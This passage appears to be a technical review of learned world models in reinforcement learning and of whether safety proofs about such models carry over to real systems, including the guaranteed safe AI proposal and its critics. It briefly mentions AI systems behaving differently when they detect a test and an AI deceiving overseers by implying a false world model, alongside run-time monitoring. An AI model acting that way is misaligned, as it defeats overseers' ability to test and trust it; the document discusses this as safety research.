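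Delgrange and colleagues first tested this in a small maze, shown to the agent as an image. The agent is sent at random into an upper corridor 80% of the time and a lower one otherwise. At the end of either corridor, going right gives a reward of 1. Going up gives about 5 in the upper corridor but about -47 in the lower one. A policy that always goes right gives the two end cells the same value, so an encoder may not learn to separate them. If it merges them, going up looks bad on average and the agent never learns to do it.

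PPO's encoder did merge the two cells, and the agent settled on always going right, for a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI's encoder kept them apart, and its return reached about 8, the return of the policy that goes up only in the upper corridor. Both figures are medians over ten runs. This experiment used a clipping range of 1/γ − 1, in line with the theorem, but clipping removes the incentive to make larger changes without preventing them.

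The main experiment used 57 Atari games, with the previous action repeated 30% of the time to make them less predictable. Over eight runs per game, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and PPO with DeepMDP's losses. It took about an hour per run, compared with 17 minutes for PPO. Its transition loss was lower than DeepMDP's by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), while the reward losses did not differ significantly.

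The Atari settings do not satisfy the return-gap theorem. The discount was 0.99 and the clipping range 0.1, so an action's probability could rise by 10% before clipping took effect, about ten times the permitted 1%. With D = 1.1, the denominator 1/D − γ is negative and the formula gives no bound. A clipping range of 0.1 would be compatible with the theorem only for a discount below 0.909, which means an effective horizon shorter than 11 steps.

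Another theorem in the paper, which proves steady improvement and convergence to the optimal policy, does permit a limit of 10%. It assumes finitely many states and actions, exact knowledge of how good each action is, data from every state and an exact solution to each policy update. These assumptions do not describe a neural network learning Atari. The scores show that the design works well in practice, and the theory explains where it came from, but the guarantee does not cover these runs.

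DeepSPI also improves its policy with real experience and uses its model only to train the encoder, not to plan. A variant called DreamSPI comes closer to what the improvement theorem describes. It trains the policy on imagined eight-step rollouts, with categorical latent codes like Dreamer's. DreamSPI learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP. Delgrange and colleagues attribute this partly to DreamSPI using only fresh data, whereas Dreamer reuses old data. DreamSPI's discount of 0.995 lowers the permitted increase to about 0.5%, but it kept the clipping range of 0.1.

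The better scores came from the version that does not rely on its model's predictions, so they provide little evidence that limiting policy changes makes planning in a learned model safe.

### Features in which every value function is linear

Spectral representations come from the theory of low-rank processes. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any well-behaved environment can be written in the same form if the two lists of numbers behind each transition probability may be infinitely long:

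P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩,  r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩.

Here φ describes a state together with an action, unlike the encoders discussed so far, which take only the observation. Substituting both formulas into the definition of a policy's value gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ + γ·Σ μ(s′)·V(s′)⟩.

The second list no longer depends on the current state or action. The value of any policy is a weighted sum of the same features, φ, so once an agent has learned φ, it only has to learn the weights.

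For instance, suppose an action leads to the kitchen with probability 0.7 and to the hall with probability 0.3, and those two probabilities are its features. Suppose also that we ignore the immediate reward and discounting. If the kitchen is worth 10 and the hall 0 under one policy, the action is worth 7. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the hall 8 under another policy, the same features give the action a value of 3.8.

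Gao and colleagues compared four ways to learn such features:

- Speder uses a finite list of features and learns them by contrasting real next states with random ones.
- LV-Rep predicts a latent variable from the state and action and then the next state from the latent variable, the same structure as Dreamer's.
- Diff-SR learns to remove noise from next states, as a diffusion model does.
- CTRL-SR learns to pick out the real next state from a set of random ones.

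CTRL-SR's task is similar to that of HOMER's classifier. At larger scale, random states can look so different from the real one that the network learns little from the task. CTRL-SR therefore adds varying amounts of noise to all the candidate states, which makes them harder to tell apart. Without the noise, its performance dropped sharply.

Each method supplied features to TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and learned from a million frames per task. On 27 simulated robot tasks with measured positions and velocities as input, all four did better overall than TD3 alone. The gains were largest on the dog and humanoid, the robots with the most complex dynamics. Diff-SR and CTRL-SR did best. Speder did worst, probably because its short list of linear features loses too much information.

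Diff-SR and CTRL-SR also learned eight tasks from 84-by-84-pixel images. Averaged over the tasks, they performed about as well as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, and they did better on the dog-standing task. They trained considerably faster because they neither plan nor generate imagined rollouts. Of the theory-based methods in this section, these two come closest to matching leading latent world models when learning from pixels.

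The accompanying PAC theorem promises a near-optimal policy after a polynomial number of episodes. It differs from the experiments in several ways:

- The theorem covers an optimistic version of the algorithm, which adds a bonus for exploring uncertain actions. In the algorithm as published, the bonus is an optional step.
- The bound grows with the number of actions, but the robot tasks have continuous actions, of which there are infinitely many.
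- The theorem assumes that a finite set of candidates contains the exact features, while the networks learn a finite approximation by gradient descent.

An ablation shows that the last difference matters. Features learned from transitions are sufficient in theory, but also training them on values improved performance on every task tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that the finite features had lost information needed to represent the value functions. For Diff-SR on images, training the encoder jointly with the features could also lead to collapse, so they trained the encoder with a reconstruction loss instead.

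The code still builds value functions on φ because of the equation that makes values linear, but the exploration guarantee does not extend to continuous robot tasks. The learned features replace rollouts instead of making them more reliable, so good scores here do not show that a model's long-range predictions are accurate.

### Leaving out what the agent cannot influence

Features that describe the whole transition must include everything that changes, even a television playing in the background. Reconstruction has the same drawback. Predicting costs avoids this problem, but the latent state then depends on the task.

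Predicting actions is a third option, which MusIK uses on combination locks. The agent's choices do not affect the television programme, so training an encoder to infer the action from two observations does not reward it for representing the programme. Tian and colleagues describe such inverse models as task-independent but still able to extract what matters for control.

In 2022 Lamb and colleagues used this idea to separate the part of the state that the agent controls from background noise that has its own dynamics. Their method predicts the first action taken between two observations, which may be many steps apart. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) identified environments where this method fails to learn the correct latent state. It corrects the method by adding a latent dynamics model, so the encoder must also support predictions of the next latent state. Tian and colleagues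 needed a similar addition in LQG control, where predicting costs one step ahead did not ensure that the encoder and the dynamics were consistent with each other.

The encoders in these methods are designed to discard only what the agent cannot influence. That may include a vehicle driven by someone else, even though it matters a great deal for safety.

### How much of each proof applies

| Result | Theorem | Experiment | Main differences |
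|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-driven LQG control (Tian and colleagues) | Excess cost shrinks as 1/T in linear systems | MuZero, a related design, plays board games and Atari | MuZero's tasks are nonlinear, and it uses neural networks and a multi-step loss |
| DeepSPI in the maze (Delgrange and colleagues) | Bound on the gap between real and predicted return | Return of about 8, against 4.8 for PPO | Clipping range matches the theorem but does not strictly enforce its limit |
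| DeepSPI on Atari | Same bound | Better overall than PPO and DeepMDP on 57 games | Clipping begins at a 10% increase, while the theorem allows about 1% |
| DreamSPI | Predicted improvement carries over, minus an error term | Median Atari score below PPO and DeepMDP | Clipping begins at 10%, while the theorem allows about 0.5% |
| Spectral representations (Gao and colleagues) | Near-optimal policy after polynomially many episodes | Comparable to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on eight pixel tasks | Continuous actions, approximate features and an optional exploration bonus |

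## Proving safety properties on a learned latent model

The bounds for DeepSPI and the other methods above limit errors in return or cost, but a safety proof has to limit the probability of a particular event, such as a collision. A verifier, a program that proves mathematical statements, can prove such a limit for a learned model because all the model's equations are known. The real system's equations are not fully known, so applying the result to that system also requires a bound on how much it differs from the model.

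### From the model to the real system

Suppose a controller runs for T steps from a start state s₀, drawn from a distribution D₀ over a set S₀. Let sₜ be the real system's state after t steps and ŝₜ the model's state, with the same start state and controller. The argument has three parts.

1. The verifier proves that, from every start in S₀, the model stays more than a distance Δ away from all unsafe states.
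2. Measurements establish that the two trajectories usually stay within Δ of each other: P[maxₜ ‖sₜ − ŝₜ‖ ≤ Δ] ≥ 1 − α.
3. Future runs have the same start distribution, controller and environment as the measured ones.

A real run can then become unsafe only if the mismatch exceeds Δ, so

P(real run is unsafe) ≤ α.

If the model is stochastic, the verifier may be able to prove only that the model comes within Δ of an unsafe state with probability at most p. The bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is then p + α, so proving that p is below 0.01% achieves little if α is 5%.

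Conformal prediction is a common way to obtain Δ. The engineer makes a set of real runs and records the largest mismatch in each. With 99 runs and α = 5%, Δ is the 95th smallest of these values. A new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the runs, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within Δ. This works for any distribution, but it needs at least 1/α − 1 runs. A failure probability of one in a million would require 999,999 runs of the real system.

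The engineer could also count failures in the same runs, which gives a statistical guarantee of similar strength without a model. But Δ limits the difference between whole trajectories, so with the model the engineer can check a new unsafe region without more real runs. A new controller does require new runs, because it may take the system to states where the model is less accurate.

### Auto-encoded MDPs

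Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, compress an environment into a model small enough for a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event by working through all the states. They record the behaviour of a policy trained by any deep-learning method and use the recordings to train an encoder that turns each state into a string of bits. From the same recordings, they also learn latent dynamics for these strings and a new policy that imitates the original but sees only the bits.

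The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" directly from the environment into reserved bits, which keeps unsafe states apart from safe ones. The guarantee applies only to the new policy, so the user has to deploy that policy.

Let L be the share of probability that the latent dynamics misplace at each step, averaged over the states the new policy visits in the real environment. The model's probability of an event then differs from the real one, on average over these states, by at most

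γL / (1 − γ).

These are discounted probabilities, so later failures count for less.

To estimate L, the user runs the new policy, records the probability the model gave to each latent state that followed, subtracts it from 1 and averages the results. After ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, the average is within ε of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, that takes about 22,000 steps. But with γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies any error in L by 99, so estimating the bound to within 0.01 takes about 220 million steps.

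The estimate is also too high whenever the next latent state is uncertain. If two next states are equally likely, even a perfect model gives each a probability of ½, so the estimate is ½ although L is 0.

The first version of the method tended to collapse, and it trained on substitutes for the quantities in the bound. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) trained on the quantities themselves and produced the new policies up to ten times faster. They tested the method on five standard control tasks, each described by two to eight measured numbers instead of images. The last column of the table applies the formula above to their estimates of L.

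| Task | Latent states | Discounted failure probability in the model | Upper estimate of L | Limit on the error in that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 3.2% | 0.40 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0% | 0.38 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.2% | 0.65 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 7.0% | 0.13 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 3.5% | 0.54 | 53 |

No probability can be wrong by more than 1, so these limits are uninformative. A limit of 0.1 would require L to be about 0.001. The failure probabilities are correct for the latent models, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how much they differ from those for the real tasks.

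The models may still be much better than the bound indicates, since the new policies performed about as well as the originals in the real environments. Delgrange and colleagues found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots. The bound also cannot reveal a change in the environment, because L describes only the conditions under which the user measured it.

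### Replacing the camera with a deterministic model

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, carried out all three parts of the argument for controllers that act on images. They assumed that the equations of motion are known, so they learned a model only of the camera. Their network, much like a reconstruction network, draws the 96-by-96 greyscale image that the camera would produce in a given physical state. The user supplies the state variables, so there is no encoder. Training penalises both pixel errors and differences between the controller's actions on the drawn image and on the real one.

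The verifier starts with a small box of initial states. It computes a set containing every image the network could generate from those states, then a set containing every action the controller could take in response to those images. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this for 20 steps. Each set includes every possible outcome and may include some impossible ones, so if the final set of states lies inside the goal region, every run of the model from that box reaches the goal.

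Earlier work generated the images with a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which takes random numbers as well as the state as input. These numbers have no physical meaning, so there is no principled way to choose the range the verifier should consider. With a range of −0.8 to 0.8, the images for a single state vary, so the possible actions vary too, and the sets of reachable states grow at every step. A deterministic network generates one image for each state. In a revised version of the paper, using a deterministic network made the sets of reachable states between 2 and 637 times smaller.

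Removing the randomness also brought the model closer to the real system. On CartPole, the mismatch Δ at 95% probability fell from 1.472 to 0.093. Safe Autonomous Systems, the lab that did the work, called this the more surprising result in its announcement, *New preprint*.

Geng and colleagues divided each task's start states into thousands of cells and made 100 real runs from each cell to find which cells always succeed. The last two columns show the share of successful cells that the verifier could certify.

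| Task | Goal at step 20 | Δ | Certified for the model | Certified after adding Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pole within 12° of upright | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | Position of at least 0.5 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | Angle within 0.15 radians | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The verifier never certified a cell that failed in the real runs. CartPole lost the most because subtracting 0.093 radians from its limit of 12° (0.209 radians) means the model has to finish within 0.116 radians, or 6.7°. CartPole is also unstable, so small errors in the drawn images soon become large differences in the pole's angle.

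The 95% applies to starts drawn from all of D₀, not to each cell, so the 5% of runs with a larger mismatch could all begin in certified cells. If starts are spread evenly over CartPole's cells, at most 13% of them are in certified cells, and the theorem alone would allow the real system to fail on 38% of those. Measuring Δ only on runs from certified cells would fix this.

The "real system" in these tests was a simulator with its own image renderer. The revised paper adds a braking task but no longer transfers its certificates to the real system, leaving that step for future work. It also warns that the model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting. For example, a network that generates only one image per state cannot represent the same state in different weather.

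### Putting the weather back

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores the variation in a form that a verifier can process. Its network takes as input the physical state and a few quantities such as light intensity. The user chooses a range for each quantity, and the verifier covers every combination within those ranges, even if conditions change from one step to the next.

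The test case was a car that has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's distance from the obstacle and its speed. The controller receives the exact speed but estimates the distance from a 32-by-32 image, and each run lasts 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. The procedure first looks for failures by simulation. For the remaining cells, it works forwards from the start states and backwards from the collision to prove that the start states cannot lead to a collision.

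With colour images, the procedure took 550 hours on a graphics processor to prove 4,677 of 10,000 cells safe and find a failing run in 3,498 others. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells had not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole task would take about 3,600 hours.

More accurate vision networks are harder to verify. In ten hours, the procedure verified 120 cells for a small convolutional network that misjudges distances by 0.38 metres on average. For a larger attention-based network with an error of 0.17 metres, it verified only ten.

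These proofs cover the first part of the argument. The network learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues measured its accuracy on other simulated images, but they did not bound how much it can differ from a camera.

### Safety filters in a Dreamer-type latent space

Nobody can write down equations for some failures, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learned both the dynamics and the definition of failure. They trained a latent world model on recorded robot data, and a classifier ℓ(z) on images labelled safe or failed, so that ℓ is positive for safe latent states and negative for failures. The safety value of a latent state is then

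V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]},

where z′ is the next latent state after action a. In a deterministic model, V is negative if the robot has already failed or if no sequence of actions can prevent it from failing later. The robot follows its normal policy while V is positive. Once V falls to zero or below, a filter replaces the policy's action with the one that leads to the highest V. The same filter can protect a learned policy or correct a person operating the robot by remote control.

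For a system with a few variables and known dynamics, engineers can solve this equation numerically on a grid. The latent state in the simulations has 544 numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated V by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts. They have no bound on the error of this approximation, so they have no proof that the filter is safe, even within the learned model.

Averaging in the formula can also hide a danger when the model is random. If an action leads to a state with V = −1 in 10% of cases and V = 1 in the rest, the average is 0.8 and the filter allows the action. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could instead use the worst of several sampled outcomes.

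The filters worked well in practice. In a simulated driving task simple enough to solve exactly, the filter's division into safe and unsafe states closely matched the true one. The safety monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984 (1 is perfect), and filtering reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy alone. On a real Franka robot arm, the filter prevented spills from an open bag of sweets, including with bag colours and backgrounds absent from the training data.

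Even an exact solution would give a guarantee that depends on the data used to train the model and the classifier. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that a filter can confidently classify a dangerous, unfamiliar situation as safe. Their filter tracks the model's uncertainty alongside the latent state and treats high uncertainty as a hazard, so the robot turns back before it reaches unfamiliar situations. They report that this worked in simulation and on a Franka arm.

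Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold with conformal prediction. Calibrating on familiar data can limit how often the filter raises false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often it misses unknown hazards, because there is no representative sample of them to calibrate on. The uncertainty estimate may also fail, as ensemble disagreement did in *Biased Dreams*.

### How many steps to trust

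Another approach certifies how far ahead a model's predictions remain accurate. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, estimates the error after H steps as

Err(H) = d · (1 + e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^((H−1)λ)).

Here d is the median one-step error in the latent state, and λ is the rate at which the model's dynamics magnify small differences. The trust horizon is the largest H for which Err(H) stays below a chosen tolerance.

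With a one-step error d = 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.2, the horizon is 20 steps if λ is 0 and 11 steps if λ is 0.1. Halving d doubles the first horizon to 40 steps but extends the second only to 16. For unstable systems, a more accurate model therefore extends the horizon only modestly.

Both d and λ are estimates, so the formula alone proves nothing. Wang therefore multiplies the error curve by a safety factor chosen by conformal prediction. For a new test drawn in the same way as the calibration tests, the certified horizon then does not exceed the true one with probability at least 1 − α. In 50 tests on simulated manipulation tasks, the certified horizon never exceeded the measured one, which puts the violation rate below 5.8% with 95% confidence. The certified horizons were typically two thirds as long as the measured ones, but all were between one and eight steps, shorter than the 15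 steps DreamerV3 imagines. Wang did not find that the certificates improved planning.

Symmetry can extend such a certificate to situations outside the calibration data. If rotating the whole scene rotates both the model's prediction and the real outcome by the same angle, the prediction error is the same size at every angle, so a certificate calibrated at one angle holds at all of them. On a tabletop, this works for rotations about the vertical axis but not for tilting, because gravity breaks the symmetry.

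In one test, a model without built-in symmetry exceeded its certified error in 40% of cases after calibration at one range of angles and in 11% after calibration at four, while the symmetric model never exceeded its certified error. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves that symmetry keeps the error constant, though a constant error can still be large. The paper also applies the growth-rate method to released TD-MPC2 models, which lack this symmetry, and finds that the estimated horizons do not get steadily more accurate as the models get larger.

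A trust horizon limits the error in the latent state but doesn't limit the probability of an accident. In the tests by Vakalis, speed made up only a small part of the latent state, so an error within the tolerance could still hide a dangerous speed. Certificates based on conserved quantities such as energy have a similar weakness. According to *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026), a model can keep its internal version of energy constant while the true energy drifts.

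*Reduced-Order Models* (2026) puts the certified horizon of classical simplified engineering models at tens of seconds. Learned latent models can produce stable rollouts for longer and in more complicated settings, but those horizons are "empirical, not certified".

### The largest system with a complete proof

Of these methods, only the one Geng and colleagues tested in 2025 combines a proof about the model with a measured mismatch small enough to give a useful limit on the probability of failure. The systems they tested have two to four state variables, known equations of motion and one fixed controller. The proofs cover 20 steps and hold with 95% probability. The experiments use a simulator in place of the real world. None of these methods gives a useful limit on the probability of failure for a system whose encoder and latent dynamics were both learned from images.

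## What the gap implies for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that even highly capable AI systems are safe, and their plans also depend on a proof about a model holding in the real world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for highly capable systems, because testers may miss serious failures and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. Above some level of risk, they want developers to show that a system is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to.

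### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. The AI system can be a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

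The definition also requires the world model to cover every possible future effect relevant to the specification. A model of the delivery robot could leave out the colour of the walls but not the person at the crossing. MuZero's training target, value equivalence, does not ensure this coverage.

### Where Dreamer and MuZero fit

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully.

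| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough weight to particular human-made models |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
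| 4 | Models that a formal proof shows to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

Dreamer and MuZero belong at Level 1. Dreamer 4 can generate what a Minecraft player would see next, but nobody can read the rules of the game from its 2 billion parameters. The definition does not explicitly exclude a black-box model, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must be able to trust the model's correctness, so it should ideally be interpretable. All the methods they discuss for building a world model aim at Level 2 or higher. They also warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in novel situations.

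Established safety standards don't solve this problem. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) points out that they assume an independent ground truth against which engineers can validate a simulator. A learned simulator has no built-in physics to check, so its own reliability is in doubt. The paper proposes a ladder of criteria, from L0 to L4, for deciding when results from such a simulator count as evidence. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, even accurate predictions would not be enough, because errors in memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

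### The argument

The evidence on latent models suggests the following argument about guaranteed safe AI.

1. A proof about a model applies to the real world only as far as the model matches it.
2. In open-ended domains nobody can write an adequate model by hand, so a machine has to learn it.
3. The learned latent models that work at scale have no useful bound on their error.
4. The learning algorithms that do have bounds don't work at that scale.
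5. A proof relative to a learned latent model is therefore not yet a guarantee about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept the first premise and largely accept the second. They say engineers can write models for aircraft controllers, but perhaps not models accurate enough for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems.

The third and fourth premises describe the state of research in December 2026. Audits found large errors in latent models even on simple control tasks, and the error bounds calculated for auto-encoded MDPs were too large to be informative. The problems that provable algorithms have solved are mostly combination locks and gridworlds, and the algorithms' bounds grow quickly with the number of latent states. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but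 calls them "challenging to construct".

Better algorithms could overturn either premise, so the conclusion applies only to what proofs can guarantee now. The conclusion also depends on how accurate a model needs to be.

### How small the error has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They illustrate this with a formula. Suppose the verifier proves that a policy meets the specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

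(1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Chance of a model error per step (ε) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only 37% assurance over 1,000 steps, and 99% assurance requires an ε of about 0.00001. Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, so 99% assurance would require an ε of about 0.0000005. The real system may be much safer than this, because many model errors are harmless and the formula cannot account for that.

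An engineer also has to establish ε, and showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 independent steps with no model errors. That is equivalent to 300 runs of 1,000 steps each. As with conformal prediction, counting failures in those runs would give a similar guarantee without a model.

The formula also requires a definition of "wrong". A model that predicts a speed of exactly 5 metres per second will almost always be slightly wrong, while one that predicts a speed between 4.8 and 5.2 metres per second is wrong only when the real speed falls outside that range.

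### Models that allow for the worst

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend conservative over-approximation where it is feasible, meaning that the model predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Like the sets that Geng and colleagues' verifier computed, this range includes some impossible outcomes in order to cover all the possible ones.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop on a good road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. If the model allows any coefficient from 0.3 to 0.8, the verifier has to use the lowest value and require 68 metres. The car will often brake earlier than necessary, but nobody has to know the exact friction. If the road is icy and the coefficient is 0.1, the car needs 204 metres and the proof doesn't apply, so the engineer still has to choose a range that contains the true coefficient.

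The same method can represent people without predicting them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier should check all of them. Suppose a person near a robot may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot can stop in half a second, it only has to allow for the metre the person could cover in that time. After ten seconds, the person could be anywhere within 20 metres of where they started.

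This works well when a system can quickly return to safety, but less well when harm can develop through a long chain of human choices. A reader might do almost anything with a chatbot's answer, so a model that covers every possible reaction will include harmful ones. The verifier would then reject nearly every useful answer.

With a latent model, the engineer also needs to know how wide to make the range of latent states. The range is safe to use only if it includes the encoding of the true next state, and proving this requires the missing error bound. A wide range can also mean that little can be certified, as Geng and colleagues found with CartPole.

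### Many theories instead of one

A single trained network also tends to make confident predictions where it has no data. A Bayesian model addresses this weakness by keeping a probability for every theory that fits the evidence. Suppose the delivery robot's recordings contain no runs through the right aisle. One theory predicts that the aisle is clear and another that a person is standing there. If the second theory had a probability of 1% before the data arrived, it still does afterwards, because both theories explain the recordings equally well. A verifier that allows a collision risk of only 0.1% would keep the robot out of the aisle.

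Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has proposed a cautious AI system of this kind. Exact Bayesian calculations are usually intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability, or using a sampling method that refines theories as data arrive. They expect both methods to approach the right probabilities with more computation, and say the theories could be causal models that people can inspect. This approach would produce a Level 2 model, or possibly Level 4 with further checks.

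This reply deals most directly with poor coverage. But convergence in the limit does not bound the error when training stops, and a sampler that misses the 1% theory will miss the danger. The candidates must also include the true theory or one close to it, which is as hard to check as the realisability assumption in the block MDP theorems.

### Monitoring and short horizons

A model error may do no harm if the system detects it in time. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a run-time monitor that checks for signs that the world model is inaccurate. If it finds any, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. The backup controller is needed because some systems, such as a car in traffic, can't safely switch themselves off.

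A monitor and backup controller could greatly increase assurance. Suppose ε is 0.001 per step and they prevent harm from 95% of model errors. The rate of uncaught errors is then 0.00005 per step, and assurance over 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 95%. To reach 99% assurance, they must prevent harm from 99% of errors.

That success rate needs its own evidence, and it has to hold for errors nobody has seen before. A monitor also works only if the mismatch shows up before the damage is done. A slow drift in temperature leaves time to react, but a wrong prediction about whether a bag will tear may not. A monitor that compares predicted and observed latent states can miss a dangerous error in speed for the same reason that a trust horizon can.

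Another suggestion is to approve the system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. With an ε of 0.001, a 50-step period has 95% assurance. Over twenty consecutive periods, however, assurance falls back to 37% unless the checks between them catch errors or return the system to a safe state. Short periods do make verification easier, because there are fewer possible futures to examine.

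### Models written as code

The second premise depends on the assumption that if people can't write the model, it has to be a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could instead write the model as a probabilistic program, which human experts would then audit. Such a program could reach Level 3, and possibly Level 4. They expect the main difficulty to be making it predict accurately.

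*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes what happens when this succeeds. If someone specifies an environment's rules in symbols and a program reproduces them exactly, running the program forward adds no error, however many steps it takes. Errors can still come from the specification and from perception. For example, the program might calculate exactly what happens when a robot moves towards a person, but the system still has to recognise the person in the camera image.

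The encoder performs that task, so the code removes the error in the latent dynamics but not the error in the encoder. Geng and colleagues divide the work in a similar way by combining known equations of motion with a learned camera model.

This reply is strongest for systems whose rules people already know, such as software or electrical circuits. The argument doesn't apply there because its second premise is false. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to combine levels, with a rigorous model of its machinery and a weaker model of the people around it. Any guarantee that depends on both models is only as reliable as the weaker one.

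### What a dangerous planner would prove

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans with high reliability. They reason that if AI systems can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

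The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives this some support, since an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. But a model can be accurate enough to make an AI system dangerous without being accurate enough for a guarantee. Suppose a harmful plan has 1,000 steps and fails if the AI's model is wrong at any of them. With an ε of 0.0023, the plan succeeds 10% of the time, which would be alarming. A 99% guarantee that the model is right at every step, over the same number of steps, requires an ε about 230 times smaller.

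A planner also has an easier task than a verifier. It needs only one plan that works, so it can avoid situations it predicts badly, as MuZero's search tends to do, and correct mistakes along the way. A verifier needs a safety model that is right about whatever the AI system might do.

Even if the AI has an accurate model, people may not be able to use it. Richens and colleagues' method extracts the model from the agent's choices between goals, and an AI trying to deceive its overseers could make choices that imply a false model. The method also can't produce a model until the dangerous system already exists. The reply makes it plausible that accurate models are possible in principle, but it doesn't show that people will have one they can check before they need it.

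### The critics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

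Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats or collect the data to initialise the models. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of a human body's life. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

A comment published with the essay calls this a straw man, because the 2024 paper mentions DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list of known pathogens does not require a simulated body. But the paper also describes a system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against the second proposal but weak against the first.

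Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter countered that this protects a program's own behaviour but not everything the program affects. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it's much harder to prove that a series of innocent-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model must still cover such effects if they matter to the specification. Omohundro's priority is to secure the infrastructure so that attacks by AI systems fail whatever those systems intend.

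In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes two objections that bear on latent models. He maintains a widely used software-testing program and supports formal verification as one method among several. His first objection is that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. This matters little if the verifier only checks an AI system's outputs against a compact, readable world model. But if the world model is itself a network like Dreamer 4, verification has to cover billions of parameters. Verification was already very slow for the braking controllers that Akinwande and colleagues tested.

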